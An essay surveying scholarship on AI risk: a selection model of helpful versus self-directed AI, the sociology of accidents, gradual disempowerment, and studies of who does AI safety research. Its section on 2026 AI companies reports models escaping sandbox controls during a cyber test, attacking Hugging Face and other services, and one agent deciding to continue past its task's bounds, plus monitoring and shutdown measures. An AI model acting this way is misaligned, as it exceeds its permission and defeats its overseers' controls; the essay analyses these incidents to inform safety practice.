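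People may also stop evaluating AI systems, because evaluation takes effort and, if everyone benefits from the result, each person would rather leave the work to others. Lo and Zhao show that selection among humans then removes the careful evaluators. Their model treats evaluating or not evaluating as an inherited habit, which is odd because governments and companies could pay somebody to evaluate the systems.

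Punishment favors real helpfulness only when the penalty is neither too small nor too large. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, people misjudge 10% of systems, and any system they judge self-directed loses part of its offspring. Helping reduces a system's offspring by 10%, faking helpfulness by 15%, and escaping control by 20%. Real helpfulness wins if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, openly self-directed systems do better. Above it, occasional wrongful punishment reduces helpful systems' offspring so much that faking does better.

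Even if selection favours some helpfulness, people may need more. If a self-directed copy does twice as much harm as a helpful copy does good, at least two-thirds of copies must be helpful for the human population to keep growing once AI greatly outnumbers people and its effects outweigh everything else. In the illustration, selection stops at 60%. Lo and Zhao prove that an AI population unable to restore itself cannot drive humans to extinction in their model, because as people decline they repair fewer machines, and the machines decline too. An AI population that can outgrow humans without any help is not limited in this way, and the human population shrinks towards zero.

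In intermediate cases, chance can decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 histories with the same starting point, differing only in when failures occurred. In 52% of them, selection raised helpfulness enough within ten human generations to keep the human population growing. More early failures could save humanity by slowing the growth of AI while people were still increasing their capacity to repair it.

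Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody can yet estimate the main quantities. They assume how AI affects human population growth instead of deriving it from an economy, and they leave out most institutions. They also assume that copies in a lineage act independently, but copies of today's models share their weights, so their mistakes may well coincide. If all the copies made the same choice in each period, a mixture would bring no advantage. With the numbers above, the entirely helpful lineage would then win if people wrongly restored fewer than about one in five self-directed copies, and the entirely self-directed lineage would win above that rate.

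A further difficulty is that selection in this model is slow. Most of the results describe where selection eventually leads, but Lo and Zhao also calculate how long it takes. In three examples that start from a largely helpful population, the typical time was between 600 and 2,200 cycles of training and deployment, or 12 to 45 human generations. At two cycles a year, the quickest case takes three centuries. Developers can change a model's behaviour in months, so for now their choices will affect AI far more than this kind of selection will.

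## 1984 to 2026: organisations, institutions and the social sciences

If developers' choices shape AI faster than selection does, much depends on how AI companies make decisions. Since the 1970s, sociologists have studied organisations that run dangerous technology, and one of their best-known books predates the Extropians' magazine. The early writers on AI risk seldom used this work, perhaps because it deals with accidents in which no machine had a goal of its own.

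### Normal accidents

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, partly melted. The pumps that fed water to its steam generators had stopped. Backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left the valves on the backup pumps' pipes closed two days earlier, and a repair tag covered a light that would have revealed the mistake. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and stuck open, but its indicator light showed only that the controls had signalled it to close. The operators thought the reactor held too much water, so they cut the flow of emergency coolant.

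The sociologist Charles Perrow concluded in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that ordinary failures can be dangerous in combination. In his terms, a system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see at the time. It is tightly coupled if a failure spreads before anyone can intervene. A university is complex, but there is usually time to fix a problem in one department before it affects the others. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers understand how it fails. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident even if everyone does their job, and he called this a normal accident.

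Adding backups helps less when a single fault can disable them all. If three safeguards each fail independently once in 100 trials, all three will fail together once in a million. But if a shared fault, such as a bug in common software, disables all three once in 1,000 trials, the combined failure rate is about one in 1,000, and a fourth safeguard with the same bug would hardly change it. Perrow added that every backup is another part that can interact with the rest.

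Perrow also thought that complex, tightly coupled systems need two incompatible kinds of management. Their complexity means that people on the spot must be free to improvise, but their tight coupling means that the same people must follow strict drills under central control. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected that Perrow gave no way to measure complexity or coupling, so after an accident people could describe almost any system as complex and tightly coupled.

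### How NASA grew used to damage

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Cold had stiffened the rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of a booster rocket, and hot gas burned past them and through the joint. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, studied the records for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and found that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, although many people believed they had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule.

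The designers had assumed hot gas would not damage the O-rings, but it did on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981. Engineers calculated that a ring could survive more damage than they had seen, and classed the risk as acceptable. When later flights brought worse damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised waiting for warmer weather. Their data were incomplete, and managers in effect asked them to prove that the launch was unsafe.

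Perrow did not count Challenger as a normal accident, because his theory concerns failures that nobody could have foreseen, and people had known about the faulty part for years. Vaughan's theory explains how people can see warnings and gradually stop treating them as warnings.

### Organisations that seldom fail

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow's theory, including aircraft carriers and the air traffic control system. Researchers call these high-reliability organisations. On a carrier, officers give the orders when things are quiet, but during flight operations decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. This partly answers Perrow's dilemma about management. Such organisations also reward people for reporting their own mistakes. When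 a seaman on one carrier reported losing a tool on deck, its aircraft flew to land bases until the crew found the tool, and the commander praised the seaman for reporting the loss.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two schools in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing a fence and set off a sabotage alarm that rang at other bases too. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the signal for war instead, and nuclear-armed interceptors were heading for the runway when an officer stopped them. Sagan found many such incidents and judged that the record favoured Perrow, though an optimist could answer that none of them led to a nuclear explosion.

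Crews on carriers and in control towers also have the advantage of repeating the same operations thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly. An AI company replaces its main product several times a year, and much of what its staff learned about one model's failures may not apply to the next.

### AI companies in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some safeguards reduced to see the full extent of their abilities. The models got past the controls that isolated them and broke into parts of OpenAI's infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services.

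*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes from an investigation by the evaluator METR, which found that agents recognised that the attack went beyond what their task allowed. One agent noted that the task was impossible and that its peers were attacking anyway, then concluded, "We should continue." This resembles the normalisation of deviance among NASA's engineers, though that took years to develop.

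OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, mainly frontier training runs and models in use by its own staff, and had not monitored every run that used tools. It now monitors far more, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models themselves. It also removed some shared services and separated workloads, which loosened the coupling in Perrow's sense, so that one compromised program could not provide a route to the internet by itself.

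The new rules also reverse the burden of proof the booster engineers faced in 1986. If monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

A second incident soon followed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. By then it had built a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, but a person has to give that order. The August rules aimed for an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system finding something worrying, followed by up to 30 minutes for staff to investigate. If those limits still apply, the 35 seconds make up only about 1% of the longest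 delay. Jobs now stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, which removes the human delay in the most obvious case.

Two escapes in about two months, the second after a redesign, are what Perrow would expect. A researcher who studies high-reliability organisations might be more impressed that the company stopped work over a limited breach. Two incidents are too few to show which view is right. During the second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes structured, evidence-based arguments about risk before training continues. OpenAI concedes that AI companies will struggle to make these arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complexity emerges at each new level of ability.

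Commercial pressure continued throughout. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed a joint pause with rival companies. Demand for the new Astra model was so heavy that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company that pauses alone falls behind its competitors, whereas NASA in 1986 was under pressure mainly from its own schedule and budget.

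David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when needed. Both statements could be true, since a company can add controls while its staff grow used to warnings. Vaughan's work also suggests that insiders are poor judges of this drift, because each step looks reasonable to them. Vaughan could reconstruct NASA's decisions because a presidential commission had opened the files. Settling the dispute about OpenAI would require a similar record of which anomalies the company accepted and why.

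Outside evaluators might provide an independent check. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

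The comparison with bank examiners is apt in a way that Anthropic may not have intended, because examiners can come to defer to the banks they supervise. In a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the finance professor David Beim quoted an official who had seen this happen to colleagues within three weeks of their arrival at a bank. Vaughan found a related problem at NASA, whose outside safety panel depended on the agency for its information. Evaluators work inside AI companies by invitation, without the legal authority that bank examiners have.

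### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument from companies to whole societies. It describes humans losing influence as institutions come to depend less on their labour and consent, without any AI seizing power. People steer institutions deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also without trying, because institutions need people to function. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence matters more, and that we overlook it because we have never seen an economy or a state do without it.

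In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP and pay for labour about 60%, so firms need people as both customers and workers. If AI does the work, wages shrink, and people are less able to buy things or threaten a strike. Firms that insist on human oversight fall behind, as in Critch's stories. People also stop learning skills they expect machines to take over, which makes the machines more necessary. Humans might still grow richer for a time while their share of the economy shrinks. In the worse case, companies run by AI outbid them for land and energy.

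Kulveit and colleagues analyse culture using evolutionary anthropology, which treats ideas and practices as variants that compete to spread. A belief that ruins its believers tends to disappear with them, which has limited how harmful a culture can become. That limit weakens once AI systems can create and pass on ideas themselves. An early and mostly harmless case is Sydney, a volatile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported on them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies would then adopt a similar persona after a few lines of prompting.

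The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that rulers' need for taxpayers, soldiers and officials pushed them to bargain with their subjects and extend rights to them. States that live on oil revenue have less reason to listen to their citizens. A state that taxed AI companies and automated its police would need its citizens still less, and it would no longer have officers who might refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

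Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the three systems would correct one another. Influence between them can work in any direction, as when tobacco companies used their wealth to shape both laws and attitudes. Solving a problem in one system can also move it to another. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on them. If it regulates AI-made culture to protect them, it gains power over what they think. Finally, the same incentive to replace people operates in all three systems, so they are likely to weaken together.

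A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the result depends on whether the systems worsen or repair each other's losses. Suppose people start with 100 points of influence in each system and lose one point a year in each. In the second column below, each system's yearly loss also includes 5% of the average accumulated loss in the other two. In the third, the other systems repair 5% of each system's accumulated loss every year.

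| Points lost in each system | No interaction | Systems weaken one another | Systems repair one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 years | 10 | 13 | 8 |
| After 20 years | 20 | 34 | 13 |
| After 35 years | 35 | 95 | 17 |

People lose all influence after about 36 years with reinforcement, while the loss never exceeds 20 points with repair. The first ten years look much alike in all three cases, so early data may not be enough to tell which case a society is in.

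Political scientists could challenge the argument about the state. Norway found oil in 1969 and remained a democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over long periods, reported in 2011 that oil had not generally made them more authoritarian. Institutions that are already strong may therefore survive when the state comes to depend less on taxpayers. But Norway still needed its citizens as soldiers, judges and nurses, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a state that would not need its citizens for such work.

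*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds that several scenarios of this kind assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose control. This is another difficulty, because advanced AI depends on chip factories, power grids and investors, which a society in serious disorder might not sustain. These scenarios work best if the disorder comes late, after machines can maintain those industries themselves.

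### Technologies like markets and print

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), a group drawn from political science, psychology, statistics and sociology, rejected the picture of AI as an agent altogether. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* compares large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A language model compresses a vast amount of human writing, much as prices compress scattered knowledge in Hayek's account of markets. Both lose detail, but a model can also rearrange what it has compressed. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

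More had used Hayek to argue for abolishing regulators, but Farrell and colleagues put the same idea to almost the opposite use. Markets have deposit insurance and securities regulators, and print has editors and libel law, because people fought for them. A technology can also do great harm without having goals. Farrell and colleagues say that central banks managed the economy through a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, where trouble built up until the crash of 2008. They expect similar blind spots in large models, which are least accurate about whatever was rare in their training data.

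Their weaker claim is that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that scaling them up will not change this. *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026) repeats that it is a category error to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making. In July, sixteen months after the original claim, models in OpenAI's test found ways out of a closed environment and attacked another company. The paper may be right about motives, since these agents were trying to finish a task that people had set, but the owner of a hacked server has little reason to care whether the motive came from the machine or from its instructions.

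The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make a related argument about speed in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they do not expect AI's effects to be small. They offer their view as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and advice on how to treat it. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the products that use it, their early adoption, and the slower adaptation of everything around them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to rebuild them around the new power source. If AI spreads in the same way, governments have time to respond. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks.

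The essay's argument about diffusion is a good answer to forecasts that the economy will change overnight, but it is less helpful against accidents inside the laboratory. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so how quickly customers adopt AI made no difference. A 2026 reply, *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which does not address the argument about diffusion.

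### Societies of agents

The sociologist James Evans, one of Farrell's co-authors, later argued with Bratton and Agüera y Arcas that the early picture of a single mind improving itself was wrong (*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, 2026). In their view, earlier leaps in intelligence, such as language, writing and bureaucracy, came from new ways of connecting minds. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding the economy they made possible. Evans and his colleagues expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, which can already copy themselves, divide up a task and recombine the results.

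Their most surprising evidence comes from a study of reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. Evans and colleagues found that a single model's written reasoning resembled a debate in which different voices question and correct one another. Nobody had trained the models to do this, but the pattern became more common when training rewarded only correct answers. When the researchers strengthened the pattern, accuracy rose.

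However, voices that share one set of weights may also share mistakes. Suppose nine reviewers are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority will be right only 70% of the time. One of the July agents showed another weakness of groups when it treated its peers' behaviour as a reason to carry on. Großmann also cites a 2026 experiment in which organisations of AI agents achieved their goals more effectively while becoming less aligned.

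Evans and colleagues propose *institutional alignment*, which draws on Ostrom and the economic historian Douglass North. Developers now correct a model much as a parent corrects a child, and this will not work for billions of agents. A court works because the roles of judge, lawyer and juror have clear rules, whoever fills them. Agents would also take defined roles and check one another. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software, and an AI from another branch of government might audit the labour department's AI. Evans and colleagues cite the American founders' principle that power must check power.

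A society of agents would not rule out a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense, because one company could own all the agents. Whether the agents check one another's power depends on who controls them as well as how many there are.

### What sociology adds to economics

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) criticise what they call a solipsistic way of building AI, which treats the world as independent of the system, assumes that the world will stay as it was during training, and treats other agents as part of the environment. In the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning, *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′, and it stays the same whatever policy the system follows. Once people and rival systems respond to a policy π, the probability becomes *P*π(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), which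 depends on π.

In one hypothetical example, AI booking systems in San Francisco reserve extra tables on a Friday evening to be sure of getting one for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and prices rise with the apparent demand. The restaurants end up fully booked but partly empty, although every system has done its job. The more a system exploits a pattern, the more reason it gives others to change their behaviour and destroy the pattern.

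Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that economists would recognise all this. The main idea they take from sociology and political theory is legitimacy. An AI that could predict how everyone would react might still fail to govern people, because they resist or evade decisions they had no chance to contest. A system can also change what people want, so satisfying their preferences does not always serve them.

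Sociologists have also shown why adding up individual preferences can mislead. In 1978, Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square. One will riot unprompted, another will join once one person is rioting, a third once two are, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up rioting. If the person who would join one rioter waits for two instead, only one person riots. The crowd's average disposition has hardly changed, so a developer who surveyed both crowds would find almost identical values.

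Sarkar and Faik (2026), in *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, go further and ask where values come from. They object that most alignment research treats values as belonging to individuals, even when it tries to account for norms or institutions. In the theory of institutional logics, the family, community, religion, state, market, profession and corporation each have their own standard for a reasonable decision. An engineer might delay a safety report because the method would not satisfy other engineers, while a manager might release it because the launch date is fixed, and each would be acting rationally by the standards of a different institution.

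Sarkar and Faik suggest finding out which logic dominates a company by interviewing staff, observing decisions or comparing how often phrases such as "return on investment" and "fairness metrics" appear in its documents. Counting phrases takes the least effort, but it is also the easiest method for a company to manipulate, since the company chooses what it publishes. The framework can explain why a company collected one kind of human feedback instead of another, but it explains much less about what a model will do as a result.

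### Would institutions bind something far more capable?

Defenders of the older view can reply, with some force, that institutions restrain people because people are roughly equal. Even the strongest person has to sleep, can be outnumbered and needs others' help. David Hume wrote in 1751 that if we lived among rational creatures too weak to resist us, compassion might make us treat them gently, but justice would not bind us and we would not recognise their property. There is some support for this in the history of the United States, which ratified more than 360 treaties with Native nations and broke many of them as the balance of power shifted. A historian might therefore side with Yudkowsky against Hanson on whether powerful AIs would respect human property.

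AI systems that check one another do not obviously solve this. Madison's scheme works if officials have rival ambitions and each needs the public. AI systems might have more in common with one another than with the people they are supposed to protect. People could also be unable to tell whether one superhuman system had audited another honestly.

An accurate account of present systems does not refute a warning about future ones. In 1910 it was largely right to describe aeroplanes as sporting machines, but that description would have been little help in predicting bombers. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial agent with human abilities is possible in principle, and Narayanan and Kapoor limit their prediction to the foreseeable future. Both positions are compatible with the early writers being right about a later machine.

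Trivedi and colleagues also respond to a related objection, that one well-aligned system would be safer than many systems that might race or collude. They argue that even a single system has to operate among people and institutions that react to it, and that nothing else would be there to catch its mistakes. This is persuasive for a system that needs others' cooperation, but less so for one that could impose its will on everybody.

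The reply is weaker against the sociology of accidents than against the theories of social technology, because the sociology of accidents doesn't depend on how capable the machine is. Companies with deadlines, rivals and tired staff will build any superhuman AI, probably with safeguards they only partly understand. Perrow and Vaughan give further reasons to worry about that, including for people who find Omohundro's rational agent unconvincing.

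### Observations that would separate the views

The two sides do expect different things to happen before any catastrophe.

| What to observe | If institutions can keep up | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents as models improve | Fewer per million tasks, as with airline crashes over the decades | New models defeat controls that held earlier ones |
| AI monitors watching more capable systems | They keep catching violations that testers plant | They miss more as the gap widens, or collude |
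| Why agents break rules | To finish tasks that people set | To pursue lasting aims that nobody set |
| States that need fewer workers and taxpayers | They maintain rights and public services | They cut them once citizens have lost their leverage |
| Time from a new ability to wide use | Still years or decades | Much shorter, because AI does the adapting |

The events of July 2026 support both sides. The agents were trying to complete an assigned task, which fits the social account, but they also defeated controls that their developers had trusted. Nobody can calculate an incident rate from these events because companies do not publish how many comparable tasks passed without trouble.

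Evidence about states will take longest to arrive. Kulveit and colleagues suggest earlier signs, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the proportion of popular culture that people still create. These would show whether human participation was falling. To find out whether human influence had fallen with it, researchers would need to compare these signs with changes in what governments and companies do for people.

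Good results on the other tests would be weaker evidence than bad ones, since a capable system might behave well because it suspected it was being tested. Companies could still start now to measure how well monitors perform. They already have several generations of models, so they can have an older one monitor a newer one, plant violations, and see how quickly the share it catches falls as the gap in ability grows.

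## Who does AI safety research now and which fields are still absent

Finding out whether institutions can keep up with AI requires people who understand models and people who understand organisations. In several recent studies, researchers have tried to measure how many of each work on AI safety and how often they work together. The results support the complaint that the field is narrow, but less strongly than the best-known figures suggest. The studies also do not count most of the disciplines that critics call missing.

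The field is still small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 1,100 people worked in it full-time, up from 400 in 2022. The non-technical share rose from 25% to 45% over those three years, but this may not mean that more disciplines are represented, because "non-technical" covers historians and lobbyists alike.

### A community with its own institutions

In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied what holds the field together. They call it an epistemic community, a group that shares values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. In their illustration, a computer science student worried about the ethics of AI joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and online forums, and decides to make a career of reducing AI risk. The student then takes a job building language models and keeps reading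 the forums after work.

Ahmed and colleagues looked at career advice, forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, which reinforce one another. Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive can persuade newcomers that the work is urgent, and prizes pay people to work on questions the community already considers important. Members of the community also work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, according to a talk announcement from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre. Their ideas therefore reach well beyond the forums.

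*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites the study by Ahmed and colleagues as evidence of a risk of monoculture. It proposes that researchers share their materials publicly, so that outsiders can check claims that now depend partly on trust and reputation. But most academic fields have career ladders, prizes and reputations too. Ahmed and colleagues studied one community in depth, so their work explains how AI safety perpetuates itself but doesn't show that it is more closed than neighbouring fields.

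*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer, an online publication about AI, gives both the criticism and the AI safety community's side. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. The foundation has given more than $205 million to work on transformative AI since January 2024.

The article grants that safety researchers had good reasons to leave universities, which cannot afford to train the largest models. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and overworked reviewers increasingly use ChatGPT to do their reviewing. Non-profits work faster than universities and offer much of the same freedom, without a company's communications staff vetting every paper. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum host quick, detailed discussions that anyone can read for free.

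Funders, researchers and company staff in AI safety often know one another socially and work in a few buildings in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, so they may mistake agreement for truth. David Krueger reported in 2023 that one reason researchers outside universities gave for avoiding machine learning conferences was that they already worked with everybody they wanted to talk to. An anthropologist is unlikely to come across research that circulates among colleagues like this, and even less likely to review it.

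The article also cites a paper that compares studies of scheming by AI systems with research on ape language 50 years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language in apes were too ready to see it. A closed group might not have thought to draw this warning from another discipline's history.

Some figures suggest that the community is becoming less dominant in the field. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found that established safety organisations and funders were behind five of nine safety papers (56%) in 2019, but only 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026, though the 2019 base is tiny. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* found that government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023.

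In the same dataset, interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, received about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. This casts doubt on one of Transformer's examples, in which Hendrycks blames grantmakers and Anthropic's leaders for making interpretability fashionable. Grants that small can hardly have caused so much attention, although company salaries might have.

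Newcomers to AI safety do not necessarily come from new disciplines. The 954 papers are all machine learning research, so most of their authors presumably have the usual training for that field. Moving safety research back into computer science departments might improve its peer review without adding researchers from absent fields such as ecology.

### Safety and ethics

The social scientists closest to AI safety work in AI ethics, which mostly studies harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often researchers in the two fields work together. They used keywords and a language model to identify 6,442 safety and ethics papers by 20,690 authors from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors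 with at least two papers. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations were within one field.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors account for 58% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers, and they conclude that contact between the fields depends on a handful of people. Their own check weakens this conclusion, because the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the same authors. Most of the concentration therefore has little to do with safety and ethics, since a few very busy people connect almost any research network.

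The separation between safety and ethics holds up better, but it is only partial. A chain of five steps or fewer links 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when labels are assigned at random. Just over half of the 4,564 authors also counted as "mixed" because their papers contained keywords from both lists.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the topics of 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with those of 1,780 AI safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Words about injustice, facial recognition or recourse (a way to challenge an automated decision) appeared only in the ethics papers, while words about catastrophic risk or backdoor attacks (planting a hidden trigger in a model) appeared only in the safety papers.

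Ethics and safety researchers both worry about opaque models, poor benchmarks and weak governance, but for different reasons. Ethics researchers often want an explanation that helps the person a decision affects, while safety researchers want to know what a model is computing so that they can monitor and control it.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used a language model to score how far each AI safety or AI ethics paper engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 tried to combine them, and 32 attacked the other field's approach. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other field's approach. The two fields engage with each other most often on the question of whose values an AI should follow.

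Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their scoring also counts any paper that contains little about the other field as disengaged, so the label sounds worse than it is. A paper on the circuits inside a neural network need not discuss hiring discrimination. The scores were also hard to assign. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement began at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 only after the researchers had read the model's reasons and revised some of their own judgements.

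### How safety researchers gather evidence

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when it overtook the number of ethics papers. The table shows how researchers in the two fields gathered their evidence. A paper can appear in several rows.

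| Method or evidence | 2,182 safety papers | 4,226 ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

About 24 safety papers in six years studied people. Silva and Oduro's main argument is that the field's idea of catastrophe leaves out harms to Black communities, since none of the 2,182 abstracts named them. This result follows partly from the definitions, which classify most work on social bias as ethics rather than safety. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and add measures that do not depend on that classification, such as where papers about race appear and whether they describe racial harm as a safety problem, which only three of 254 do.

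Part of the gap depends on how the field is defined. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the field should include all research meant to prevent harm from AI, partly because its boundary affects whom governments consult as experts. If Silva and Oduro's two groups were counted as one field, the share of papers that study people would rise from 1.1% to about 7% without any change in the research itself.

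Conference papers also give an incomplete picture of the field. Silva and Oduro found only 28 papers on biological risk, scheming, dangerous capabilities and methods for controlling untrusted models. These subjects are central to companies' safety policies, but much of the work on them appears in company reports and preprints. However, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included preprints and also found that safety research almost never used methods involving the public or affected groups.

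### Computer scientists ask the social questions themselves

AI researchers can address social questions even when few of them are social scientists. In *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025) studied 101,919 technical AI preprints posted between 2014 and 2024. They inferred each author's discipline from earlier publications and trained a classifier to find sentences about ethical or social concerns, including healthcare and misinformation.

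Teams with a social scientist or humanities scholar, but nobody from natural science or medicine, devoted 20.9% of their sentences to social concerns, compared with 7.8% for teams made up only of computer scientists. Yet the computer science teams produced 71.2% of all the social content in 2024, up from 49.0% in 2014, while the share from the teams with social scientists or humanities scholars fell from 25.7% to 3.8%.

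These figures are shares of a fast-growing total. If the total amount of social content grew about sevenfold, those teams produced as much in 2024 as in 2014, while computer scientists produced far more. Social scientists also publish in journals that a collection of technical preprints would miss. Markus and colleagues, who include two political scientists, treat the result as a challenge to social scientists, who need to offer something else if computer scientists now raise social questions unprompted.

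The absent fields could offer skill in research with human participants. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Technical, social and governance researchers all valued such research more than they practised it. They rated lack of time as the biggest obstacle, followed by lack of money and participants. One interviewee had to abandon a $300,000 study after losing a grant, while another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000.

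Money was one obstacle among several. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines least. They preferred human methods over the alternatives, but by a smaller margin than social researchers did, and were less sure how to use them. Some of their doubts were reasonable, since companies may replace a model before a long study of its users is finished. Other obstacles were more about status. A woman in a theoretical group avoided human studies because she feared colleagues would dismiss them as women's work, and a doctoral student described disguising social questions as ordinary AI research to satisfy an adviser.

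Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, and most interviewees already had some experience related to human research, so the wider field is probably less sympathetic to such research. They also warn of "human-washing", where researchers add a few participants to make a weak study look valid.

### Old assumptions in recent papers

Some of the early writers' assumptions have lasted. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, found in two scholarly databases in September 2024. The papers generally treated AI as a stand-alone agent, like Omohundro's, whose abilities would keep growing. Some expected people to lose control suddenly, as in Yudkowsky's rapid takeoff. Some also drew on longtermism and the duty to fill the universe with value, which resembles the Extropians'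 idea of boundless expansion.

Almost none of the papers discussed the conditions that an uncontrollable AI would need, such as chips, data centres, investors and a favourable political climate. Among the exceptions, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that physical limits and falling research productivity would slow self-improvement, and another author compared runaway AI to a corporate market that already manipulates people.

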